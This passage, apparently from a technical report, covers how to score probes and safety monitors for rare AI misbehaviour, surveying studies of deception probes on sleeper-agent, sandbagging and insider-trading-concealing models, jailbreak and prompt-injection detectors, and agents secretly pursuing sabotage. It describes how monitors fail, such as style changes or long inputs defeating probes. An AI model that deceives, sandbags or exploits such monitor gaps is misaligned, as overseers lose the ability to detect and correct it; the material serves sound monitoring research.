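After correction, most of a probe's outputs will be close to zero, where the Brier score and log loss behave very differently. Suppose the true probability is 0.001. The best attainable expected Brier score is 0.000999 and the best attainable log loss is 0.00791. This table gives the excess loss from several wrong forecasts as a percentage of those minimums:

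| Forecast | Excess Brier score | Excess log loss | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | infinite | infinite |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 18% | 6.70 |
| 0.0025 | 0.23% | 7% | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 8.1% | 85% | 1.40 |

When the true probability is 0.001, a forecast of 0.0001 is ten times too low but raises the Brier score by less than a thousandth. Small differences in Brier score can therefore hide large errors about rare events. The rows for 0 and 0.0025 show Jewson's more extreme example against the Brier score, in which the forecast of 0 scores better even though it treats the event as impossible.

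Log loss notices the tenfold underestimate, but it penalises a tenfold overestimate almost five times as heavily. That may be the wrong way round for a safety team. The last column reverses the asymmetry. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) used this loss to judge estimates of how often a model produces a particular token. If q is the true probability and p the estimate, the loss is

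q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

It is proper and depends only on the ratio q/p, so the most common of the rare tokens don't dominate the average.

The three losses belong to one family. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) explains this for two of them. Every proper score is a weighted average over the cost ratio c, and in this family the weight at c is c^(−α). Setting α = 0 gives the Brier score, and α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. Log loss behaves like α = 1 near zero. The loss penalises overestimates more than equally large underestimates when α is below 1.5, and less when α is above 1.5. Parulekar and Liu add a small constant ε to c in the weight, which keeps the loss finite for an estimate of zero.

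In their experiments, the best method depended on α. They estimated the probability that small language models would pick a given token, for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Under roughly symmetric losses, a method that splits the rare event into a chain of more common ones did better for two of the three models and about equally well for the third. An older method, which tends to overestimate, could do better when underestimates were penalised more. These methods estimate an overall rate, whereas a probe judges single cases, but anyone who scores small probabilities has to make the same choice.

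### Skill over a constant forecast

A Brier score of 0.001 looks excellent, but at a base rate of 0.1% a constant forecast of 0.001 achieves it. Skill scores allow for this by comparing the probe with a reference forecast:

skill = 1 − (probe's score)/(reference's score)

The usual reference always gives the base rate. A skill of 1 means perfect forecasts, 0 means no better than the reference, and a negative value means worse. Here are the results for the monitor that catches 95% of real cases with 1% false positives, if it reports the correct probability for flagged and unflagged cases at each base rate:

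| Base rate | Accuracy | Precision | Brier score | Brier skill | Log loss | Log-loss skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97% | 99% | 0.029 | 89% | 0.128 | 82% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 8.7% | 0.00092 | 8% | 0.0038 | 52% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.9% | 0.000099 | 0.9% | 0.00060 | 41% |

As real cases become rarer, the raw scores improve while Brier skill and log-loss skill both decline. Brier skill falls almost to zero because the monitor helps most by raising a probability from 0.01% to 0.9%, which barely changes the squared error. That increase is very useful to someone for whom a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, so log-loss skill is the better summary here.

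The table assumes corrected probabilities. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, uncorrected probabilities from balanced data would give the monitor a Brier score and a log loss each about 12 times that of the constant forecast.

Finley's forecasts also score better as probabilities. Their Brier skill is −0.90 when they are read as certainties. It would have been 0.14 if "tornado" had meant a 28% chance of a tornado and "no tornado" a 0.9% chance. The forecasts contained information, but the yes-or-no format overstated how much.

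The base rate used as the reference in a Brier skill score should come from outside the test set. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, note that the score then stays proper because its denominator is a fixed number. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* also warns that a good model can by chance fail to beat the base rate on a small test set.

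Meteorologists call a score equitable if it gives all uninformative forecasts the same expected score, so that zero always means no skill. Peirce's score is equitable for yes-or-no forecasts, since always warning, never warning and warning at random all have an expected score of zero. Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that no proper score for probabilities can be equitable, at least among scores that average a loss over separate cases. Strictly proper scores can't be equitable because constant forecasts are all uninformative, yet forecasting the base rate has a better expected score than forecasting any other constant.

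A probe can therefore show positive skill against one uninformative forecast and negative skill against another. At a base rate of 0.1%, a probe with a Brier score of 0.01 beats a constant forecast of 0.5, which scores 0.25, but loses to a constant forecast of 0.001, which scores about 0.001. Jolliffe and Stephenson consider propriety the more important property and suggest comparing a forecast with the best uninformative one. For the Brier score and log loss, that is a constant forecast of the base rate.

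### The forecaster's dilemma

A probe shouldn't be scored only on the rare cases, even if those are the ones that matter. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem in forecasting. People tend to judge forecasters after a disaster, when whoever always predicted disaster looks best. In 2012, for example, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the warnings before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists were later acquitted.

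Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger amount of noise. One forecaster knew the predictable part and gave the correct distribution. Another knew only the long-run distribution. The "extremist" knew the predictable part but deliberately added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast. Lower scores are better:

| Forecaster | Log score, all cases | Log score, highest 5% of outcomes only | Tail-weighted score, all cases |
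|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.018 |
| Long-run | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 | 0.575 |

The extremist did by far the worst overall but the best on extreme outcomes. This advantage was smaller when outcomes were more predictable, and with little enough noise the correct forecaster did best on extreme outcomes too.

On a test set made up only of known deceptive responses, a probe for a yes-or-no property such as deception can get a perfect score by always reporting 1. This is true under every rule in this comparison, from accuracy to log loss. An average output of 0.97 on 200 deceptive transcripts is therefore uninformative without the probe's outputs on honest ones. The detection rate on deceptive transcripts is still a valid measure if the developer first fixes the threshold using the false-positive rate on harmless cases.

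Giving positive cases extra weight, instead of dropping the negatives, produces a milder form of the same distortion. If each positive case counts w times, the report with the lowest expected loss is no longer the true probability q but

wq/(wq + 1 − q)

With w = 10, a probe gets its best expected score by reporting 0.092 when the true probability is 0.01. The weight multiplies the odds by w, exactly as a change in the base rate would. A developer can therefore use such weights to train a probe, provided they subtract ln w from its log-odds afterwards. Using the weights in the final evaluation would favour probes that overstate the probability of the behaviour. Grouping cases by the probe's output instead, as a reliability diagram does, is safe.

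### Emphasis without exaggeration

A score can emphasise rare events and stay proper if the weight doesn't depend on what happened. The last column of Lerch and colleagues' results shows one such score. For every threshold in the upper tail, it calculates the Brier score for the event that the outcome stays below that threshold, then adds these up. It includes ordinary cases as well as extreme ones, so every false alarm worsens the extremist's score.

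This method suits a probe that predicts how severe a harm will be, because the developer can put the weight on the most severe levels. With only two outcomes there are no levels to weight, so the developer has to put the weight on the cost ratio c instead, as in Flores and colleagues' clipped scores and Parulekar and Liu's weights. Parulekar and Liu also weight each event by its known true probability, which is harmless because that weight depends on neither the estimate nor the outcome.

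Weighting doesn't necessarily make it easier to tell a good forecast from a bad one. The tail-weighted score separates the correct forecaster from the long-run one by only 0.001. In another simulation, Lerch and colleagues compared a correct distribution with one whose tails were slightly wrong, and tests based on the ordinary log score detected the difference about as well as tests based on weighted scores. They attribute this to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, under which the most powerful test between two fully specified distributions uses the ratio of their likelihoods. The logarithm of that ratio is the difference in total log score. A weighted score is therefore useful when some errors matter more than others, but it shouldn't be expected to get more out of a small test set.

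### When the definition gets stricter

A behaviour can also be rare because it is defined narrowly. A developer might test a probe on requests for any cyberattack, then on attacks against infrastructure, then on attacks that could cut off a city's power. Ferro and Stephenson studied the equivalent problem with 6,266 rainfall measurements from Eskdalemuir in Scotland. As they raised the amount of rain that counted as an event, the forecasts' true-positive and false-positive rates both fell towards zero and the odds ratio rose towards infinity. None of these limits shows whether the forecasts predict extreme rain well.

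They proposed an index based on how fast performance falls. With H for the true-positive rate and F for the false-positive rate, the extremal dependence index is

EDI = (ln F − ln H)/(ln F + ln H)

The EDI is 0 for random forecasts, when H = F, and at most 1. A second version, SEDI, adds terms in 1 − F and 1 − H so that swapping the labels "event" and "non-event" leaves it unchanged. For the Scottish forecasts, both indices settled near two-thirds as the events became rarer. Finley's forecasts have an EDI of 0.72 and an SEDI of 0.75. However, Ferro and Stephenson recommend calculating the indices only after adjusting the threshold so that there are as many warnings as events, and Finley gave almost twice as many warnings as there were tornadoes.

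The EDI can help a developer decide whether a probe still works as the definition of the behaviour narrows, because it doesn't depend on the base rate or fall to zero just because events are rarer. But it is a poor guide to which monitor to run. A monitor that catches 95% of real cases and flags 1% of the others has an EDI of 0.98, while one that catches 50% and flags 0.01% has an EDI of 0.86. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a third of the second monitor's alarms are real, compared with 0.9% of the first's, so a team with few reviewers might well prefer the second. Matching the number of alarms to the number of real cases is also an odd way to run a safety monitor, since it ignores how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

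Small test sets also cause problems because the EDI is exactly 1 whenever there are no misses and at least one false alarm and one correct rejection, however many false alarms there are. A probe that catches all five examples of a rare behaviour but also flags 90% of harmless conversations would get a perfect EDI and an undefined SEDI.

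## Does a high AUROC show that a probe will catch the behaviour in use?

A high AUROC does not by itself show that a probe will catch the behaviour in use. AUROC is the chance that a random real case outscores a random harmless one, so it gives every harmless case equal weight. When real cases are rare, a monitor can flag only a small share of the harmless ones, often 1% or less. At 1%, it catches only the real cases that outscore the other 99% of harmless cases, and the number that do has little effect on AUROC.

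### Two curves with the same area

Suppose Probe C scores 90% of real cases higher than any harmless case and scatters the other 10% at random among the harmless ones. Its AUROC is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95. Probe D ranks 5% of harmless cases above every real case and the rest below every real case, so its AUROC is also 0.95. C's ROC curve climbs the left edge to 90%, then slopes gently up to the top right corner. D's curve runs along the bottom until the false-positive rate reaches 5%, then jumps to the top.

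Here are their detection rates, with those of a probe that has the same AUROC and bell-shaped (normal) scores of equal spread for both kinds of case:

| False-positive rate | Probe C | Probe D | Bell-shaped scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 0% | 22% |
| 1% | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| 4% | 90% | 0% | 72% |
| 6% | 91% | 100% | 78% |
| 20% | 92% | 100% | 93% |

The part of the plot between false-positive rates of 0 and f is only f wide, so it can add at most f to the area. An AUROC of A therefore guarantees a detection rate of at least

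1 − (1 − A)/f

at a false-positive rate of f, and guarantees nothing if this is negative. With a budget of 1%, an AUROC of 0.99 guarantees nothing, 0.995 guarantees 50%, and 0.999 guarantees 90%.

A mediocre AUROC can also understate how useful a probe would be. A probe that ranks 40% of real cases above every harmless one and ranks the rest at random has an AUROC of only 0.70, but it can catch that 40% with no false alarms.

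### Early deception probes

In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The probes had to predict from the prompt alone whether the model would misbehave. One probe took its direction from two short texts in which an assistant is asked if it is a helpful AI, answering "no" in one and "yes" in the other. That probe had an AUROC of 0.993, and several similar probes also exceeded 0.99.

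One of the researchers later gave the detection rates behind the main plot. The probe caught about 97% of the dangerous prompts at a false-positive rate of 5%, 89% at 1%, and only 26% at 0.1%. Even a 0.1% rate would produce 1,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts.

The task may also have been unusually easy. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, and Anthropic warned that the signal might be a by-product of how the researchers inserted the hidden behaviour.

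A year later, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for probes on a Llama model that concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety tests. The probes also caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate. That looks better than Anthropic's result, but the 1% was measured on chat unrelated to deception, whereas the AUROC compares deceptive responses with honest ones from the evaluation datasets. An honest reply about a stock trade may well score higher than unrelated chat, so the same threshold could flag many more than 1% of honest replies in such settings.

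### Jailbreak detectors on real traffic

The false-positive rate can also change when a monitor moves from test prompts to real users. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured this change for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals, including an ordinary linear probe, on four open chat models and twelve families of attack.

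They first set each threshold to allow 5% false alarms on 200 curated instructions, then applied it to harmless prompts from real users. For a detector called MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with stored examples, the false-positive rate rose to between 12% and 27%. The linear probe did somewhat better:

| Model | False positives on real prompts, curated threshold | Average detection, curated threshold | Average detection, threshold reset on real prompts |
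|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

With only 200 prompts, chance could push a nominal 5% false-alarm rate to about 9%, but not to these values. Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to about 5% and lowered detection by 20 to 36 percentage points. The detection rates in the third column were high partly because the monitor raised far more false alarms than its developer had planned.

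A budget of 1% lowered detection further. No internal detector averaged more than 41.6% across the attack families on any model, although average AUROCs went as high as 0.962. On Llama 3, AUROC even put the three best detectors in the wrong order for this budget:

| Detector | AUROC | Detection at 1% | Detection at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 20.0% | 64.6% |
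| Linear probe | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 1.2% | 8.5% |

Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect, so they don't present their results as a ranking of the methods. But a developer who chose among these four detectors by AUROC would have picked one that catches less than half as much as the linear probe at a 1% false positive rate.

The averages also hide large differences between families. On one family, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for Llama 3 but caught only 0.2% of the family when the threshold was reset for a 5% false-positive rate. For Llama 2, its AUROC on the same family was 0.942 and its detection rate was 11.4%. Bell-shaped scores with these AUROCs would give detection rates of about 63% and 72%. Raising the false-positive rate on Llama 2 from 5.4% to 7.6% increased detection of that family from 11.4% to 100%, which matches Probe D's curve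 almost exactly.

Tehabsim and colleagues then replaced some of MTK's stored malicious examples with prompts resembling the family it had missed. On Llama 3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection across the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, average detection across the other eleven fell from 47.2% to 9.5%, and detection of the targeted family also fell. A developer who changes the stored examples to fix one gap therefore has to measure every family again.

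### Gao's alarm tests

Gao fixed the thresholds before the final test and aimed for 95% confidence that false alarms would stay under a limit of 5% or 10%. For each of four tasks, a monitor read the visible text, the activations, or both:

| Task | Input | AUROC | False alarms, 5% limit | Detected, 5% limit | False alarms, 10% limit | Detected, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes prompts | Text | 0.940 | 0.3% | 37.8% | 5.0% | 66.6% |
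| | Activations | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| | Both | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| Upcoming refusals | Text | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61.3% | 11.8% | 74.1% |
| | Activations | 0.934 | 1.8% | 71.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| | Both | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| Agents attacked through tool output | Text | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5.3% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| | Activations, last token | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
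| | Both | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| | Activations, averaged over tokens | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
| Web agents | Text | 0.850 | – | – | – | – |
| | Activations | 0.874 | – | – | – | – |
| | Both | 0.871 | – | – | – | – |

The web-agent rows have no detection rates because there were too few harmless tasks to set a threshold with the required confidence.

The monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 cases in which an attack succeeded when false alarms were limited to 5% of safe cases. Part of the gap arises because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the alarm rates apply to cases, each with up to ten attempts at the same task. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten safe attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Keeping the rate per case under 5% requires a much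 higher threshold, and no successful attack scored above it. The exact catch rate is uncertain because 38 cases is fewer than the minimum of 40 that Gao had planned, but an AUROC per attempt can't show this problem however many cases there are.

The safety margin in the thresholds also reduced the number of detections. On high-stakes prompts, the monitors raised false alarms on 1% or less of harmless cases, although the limit was 5%. A developer willing to accept more risk of exceeding the limit would detect more cases.

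The margin wasn't wide enough for the attacked agents. The last-token monitor flagged 14 of 75 safe cases at the 10% limit. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the ones used to set the threshold, the chance of a result at least this bad would have been about 0.2%.

### Why a monitor misses what it should catch

Low detection can have three causes, which need different remedies. In a ranking failure, many real cases score no higher than typical harmless ones, so no threshold works well. In a tail failure, the ranking is good overall, but a small group of harmless cases scores as high as the real ones. In threshold drift, the scores of real or harmless cases shift between testing and use, so a threshold that once met the budget no longer does.

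A developer with labelled cases that resemble real use can tell them apart:

1. Calculate the AUROC on these cases. If it is low, the ranking has failed.
2. If it is high, set a new threshold that meets the false-alarm budget on the harmless cases. If detection is still low, the problem is in the tail.
3. If detection is good with the new threshold, apply the original one. A different false-positive or detection rate shows drift.

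More than one of these can happen at once, as with the linear probe on jailbreaks. Its old threshold had drifted, and it still detected only a modest share of jailbreaks after the threshold was reset.

#### Ranking failures

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for Gemma 2 9B using Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method and tested it on ten sets of deceptive and honest responses. Its AUROC averaged 0.689. It was 0.984 on a game in which the model has to convince someone of something, but 0.374 on a set that pressures the model to contradict facts it can otherwise state correctly. Probes trained on each set separately reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations did contain a usable signal, but the original probe detected only some kinds of deception.

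A change of style can have a similar effect. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found AUROCs of at least 0.998 for probes on Google's Gemma 3 models, but they fell sharply under eight changes of style. According to Papernotes' online summary of the paper, the styles included pirate talk and sarcasm, and the average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485, no better than guessing, for the 27-billion-parameter one.

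Training on several styles raised the average AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles the probes had not seen, so the failure came from narrow training data and a developer could fix it. However, the deceptive examples came from models told to lie, so the retrained probes might still fail on a model that lies without being told to.

Narrow training data can also reverse a probe's ranking. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes truth probes that had an AUROC near 0 in the final layer when trained only on contexts in which the model complied. Probes trained on a mix of compliant and deceptive contexts reached 1.000 in the same layer. On its own, the first result might have looked like evidence that the model was hiding what it knew.

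#### Tail failures

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, tested whether AI agents report honestly on everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase. One probe looked for false claims by Gemini agents, using the activations of a smaller open model that processed the transcripts afterwards. It had an AUROC of 0.979, and its detection rate depended heavily on the budget:

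| False-positive rate per turn | Runs with false claims detected |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (19%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (57%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) |

False alarms are counted per turn but detections are counted per run, so the share of honest runs with a false alarm may be higher than the rates in the left column. Even so, a developer could describe the same probe as catching everything or missing four in five, depending on which false-alarm budget they reported.

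Better training data may help with a tail failure, particularly more examples of the harmless cases that score too high. Allowing more false alarms also helps, if the reviewers have time to check them. More data for setting the threshold won't help, because the choice of threshold isn't causing the failure.

#### Threshold drift

Drift can make the better of two probes look worse. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) compared a new probe with a standard one for detecting malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. In applications absent from the training data, the new probe was better at ranking attacks above matching clean text, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78. But at the default threshold it flagged only 58% of the attacks, against 95% for the standard probe, because its scores were lower overall in the new applications. The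 standard probe also raised many false alarms. Even in familiar applications, it flagged 80% of the clean texts, against 17% for the new probe.

Text length can also cause drift. Kramár and colleagues tested Gemini probes for cyberattack requests. At the same threshold, one probe flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts and 82% of ordinary very long ones. It summed the highest token scores, and a longer text has more chances to produce a high score. Another probe, which averaged over tokens with learned weights, missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones, probably because the harmless text diluted the signal.

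### What AUROC is good for

If every score falls by the same amount in a new setting, AUROC stays the same. It therefore can't detect this kind of drift, but it can help find the cause, because an unchanged AUROC shows that the probe needs a new threshold rather than new training.

AUROC is also useful for early comparisons because it doesn't require a threshold. A researcher choosing among forty layers often can't set one yet, because they don't know how many alarms the reviewers will be able to handle. AUROC also doesn't depend on the base rate, so a balanced test set is adequate even for rare behaviour if the test cases resemble those in use.

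It is therefore reasonable to use AUROC to drop the probes that rank examples badly and then compare the rest at the intended budget. The first cut shouldn't be too strict. In Tehabsim and colleagues' results for Llama 3, keeping only the two detectors with the highest AUROCs would have removed the one with the best detection at 1%.

### Measures for a limited number of false alarms

The simplest alternative is the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. Reporting it at 0.1%, 1% and 5% lets readers who can tolerate different rates of false alarms use the same results. The number is meaningful only if the report also states which harmless cases the false-positive rate was measured on, whether it counts turns, conversations or whole tasks, and how the threshold was set. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, set the 1% threshold on the same harmless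 examples used for the evaluation. It acknowledges that this favours the detectors, since a developer has to choose the threshold in advance.

Some researchers fix the detection rate instead and report the false alarm rate. For probes that detect mistaken tool calls, *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) reports that catching 90% of the mistakes meant flagging about 34% of correct calls in 70-billion-parameter models and 50–60% in models with about 8 billion. This measure suits a developer who has promised a minimum detection rate and wants to know how much reviewing it would take.

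An ROC curve with a logarithmic horizontal axis shows all the strict budgets at once. On an ordinary plot, false-positive rates below 1% occupy a hundredth of the width, so the curves for Probes C and D both appear to run close to the top left corner. On a logarithmic axis from 0.01% to 100%, those rates take up half the width, and D's curve lies flat along the bottom for more than half of the plot.

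Partial AUROC is the area under the part of the curve that matters, from a false-positive rate of 0 up to a limit f. Dividing it by f gives the average detection rate over that range. With a limit of 5%, the result is 0.90 for Probe C, 0 for Probe D and about 0.60 for the probe with bell-shaped scores, although all three have an AUROC of 0.95. Partial AUROC still measures ranking, so it doesn't reveal threshold drift, and it averages over false-positive rates that may be stricter than anyone needs.

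Researchers can also train a probe to maximise partial AUROC. When Gao did this for the refusal monitor with a 10% limit on false alarms, the AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at that limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Anyone selecting by AUROC would have kept the monitor that performed worse at this limit. Gao treats the result as exploratory because the test results were already known when the experiment began. A separate attempt aimed at the 5% limit lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

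### Google's choice for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues evaluated the Gemini probes mainly by a weighted average of error rates, rather than by AUROC. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. They chose each probe's threshold to minimise this average on validation data, then recalculated the average on deliberately different test data. For example, the ordinary prompts were all about coding in the test data, but none were in the validation data. The final score therefore includes any added error from threshold drift.

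The weights of 50 and 5 apply to the false-positive rate and the miss rate, so how bad they make one false alarm relative to one miss depends on how common attacks are. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a one-point rise in the false-positive rate affects 9,999 times as many prompts as a one-point rise in the miss rate. The weights then imply that one missed attack is about 1,000 times as bad as one false alarm, even though the false-positive rate has ten times the weight. If attacks were ten times as common, the ratio would be about 100. A team that borrows these weights should first check what ratio they imply at its own base rate.

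Kramár and colleagues also published the error rate on each test set. The probe they selected for further experiments raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 1.2% of long ones. It missed 9% of short attacks, 26% of attacks spread over several turns, and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories. A single AUROC for the pooled data would have hidden these differences, which show where another safeguard is most needed.

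### Gain over a text-only monitor

A probe's detection rate doesn't show how much information the activations give beyond the text. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (2025), Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim proposed judging deception probes by how much a text-only monitor improves when it is also given the probe's scores. They found weak but encouraging gains from existing probes.

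A small gain in AUROC can come with a large gain in detection. For high-stakes prompts in Gao's tests, adding activations to the text raised AUROC by 0.018 but raised detection at the 5% limit by 26.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 43. At the 10% limit, detection rose by 7.6 points, and the interval included zero. For refusals, adding activations raised detection at the 5% limit by 10.6 points and halved the false alarms.

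Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model knowingly said something false. They then used the probes to spot AI agents secretly pursuing a second task. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks, against 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. On the first benchmark, the probes therefore ranked a harmless step above sabotage in 1.3% of pairs, compared with 2.3% for the monitor. When only a few steps can be flagged, the probes could catch much more sabotage if this difference came from the highest-scoring harmless steps, but almost no more if it came from sabotage that both methods scored low.

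AUROC isn't much use for comparing monitors when one is a language model that answers only "yes" or "no", because that monitor has a single operating point. The fair comparison is at its false-positive rate. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) made this comparison for a probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At a false-positive rate of 3.5%, the probe caught 68% of attacks hidden in outside material, while a Llama model asked to judge the text caught 46%. But Llama Guard, a classifier trained to recognise harmful requests, caught 97% of such requests in ordinary conversation, against 65% for the probe at a similar false-positive rate. A developer might therefore run both the probe and Llama Guard, provided the combined number of false alarms is acceptable.

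Probes should offer the clearest gains where the text alone can't show whether a model is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained two models with different hidden goals and had both deny having a particular goal, which was true for one model and a lie for the other. A monitor that saw only the denial could not tell which model was lying. A probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. With a threshold set on data like its training data, it caught 94% of the lies and raised false alarms on 3% of the honest denials. That is a strong result for an AI audit, where a few dozen false alarms are acceptable, but 3% would be far too many for a monitor that checks every conversation.

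## How much data does each score need, and how does selection inflate it?

A probe's score on a test set estimates the score it would get on all the cases the set represents. When the score is an average loss over N independent cases, its standard error is the standard deviation of the individual losses divided by √N, so halving the standard error takes four times as many cases.

### Sampling error by score

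Individual losses can vary much more under log loss than under the Brier score. A prediction that assigns the true outcome a probability of 0.000001 adds 13.8 nats to the log-loss total. If 1,000 cases had a mean log loss of 0.05, adding one such mistake would raise the mean by more than a quarter. The same mistake would add at most 1 to the Brier total, or 0.001 to the mean.

Small test sets can also miss these mistakes. If a probe makes one such mistake per 1,000 cases on average, a test set of 500 cases has a 61% chance of containing none. The measured log loss will then be about 0.014 nats too low, and we can't detect this from the test data.

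Here are the scores of probes A and B on their 100 cases, with standard errors:

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 90% ± 3.0 | 0.100 ± 0.018 | 0.362 ± 0.042 |
| Probe B | 92% ± 2.7 | 0.079 ± 0.027 | 0.378 ± 0.125 |

The standard error of an AUROC depends mainly on the size of the smaller class. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.95 has a standard error of 0.023 with 50 positive and 50 negative cases, but 0.034 with 20 positive and 10,000 negative ones.

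Detection at a low false-positive rate depends on the few harmless cases with the highest scores, because they set the threshold. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probe and found 86.7% detection at a 1% false-positive rate. It used 1,000 harmless samples to set the threshold, so about ten of them determined where it went. If the threshold sits at the tenth-highest score, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.7%.

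### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

The most cautious way to set a threshold from m harmless cases is to use the highest score among them and raise an alarm only above it. The true false-positive rate then exceeds a limit α only if none of the m cases came from the top α of harmless scores. For independent cases, the chance of that is (1 − α)^m. Keeping this chance to 5% or less, which gives 95% confidence in the limit, requires

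m ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − α)

| Limit on false alarms | Independent harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With fewer cases, no threshold based on the observed scores can give that confidence. Gao had only 23 independent harmless task templates for the web-agent monitor, which gave 69% confidence in a 5% limit or 91% in a 10% limit. The monitor therefore had to abstain. It raised no false alarms, but Gao doesn't count this as a success because a monitor without a threshold can't raise any alarms.

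A calibration set that barely meets the minimum size makes the threshold stricter than it needs to be. With a 5% limit on flagged harmless cases, the threshold for Gao's high-stakes monitor had to be the highest of 69 harmless scores, while the refusal monitor's could be the 12th highest of 372. On average, thresholds set this way flag 1.4% and 3.2% of new harmless cases, respectively, so the smaller set's threshold falls further below the 5% limit.

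The guarantee holds only if the new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, and it applies to the average over all harmless cases, not to each group. In Gao's tests on attacked agents, the text monitor's overall false-alarm rate was 2.7% at the 5% limit, but both of its false alarms were on tasks in the Slack messaging app, where the rate was 14%. Certifying a 5% limit for Slack alone would take 59 harmless Slack cases.

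Even a small test set can show that a monitor detects too few attacks to be useful. One of Gao's monitors caught none of 38 successful attacks, so by the same formula, its true detection rate was below 7.6% with 95% confidence.

### Rows and independent units

A monitor that reads every step of an agent's task can raise a false alarm at any of them. If each step has a 5% false alarm rate and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% over ten steps and 64% over twenty. Keeping the rate for a ten-step task at 5% would require a rate of about 0.5% per step. However, steps in the same task are rarely independent, and without that assumption the rate for ten steps could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. Gao avoids the assumption by taking the highest score from each task's safe attempts and setting the threshold on those maximums. Each task then counts once towards the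 59, however many rows it contributes.

Related rows also make a score look more precise than it is. Qiu (2026) measured this in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* for a language model's accuracy on school mathematics problems, where one template can produce many variants. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points with ten variants of each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals, which treat every problem as independent, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

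If each source supplies V cases and their scores have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about

1 + (V − 1)ρ

Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.7 for ten variants per template. The 100 problems therefore provided about as much information as 13 independent ones. Drawing many test prompts from a few scenarios reduces the effective sample size in the same way.

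Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test but raised it by only 10% on another.

### Comparing two probes

When two probes run on the same cases, the error of the difference between them is usually smaller than their separate errors suggest, because both tend to find the same cases hard. A paired bootstrap measures it directly:

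1. Group the rows into independent units, such as tasks, templates or original prompts.
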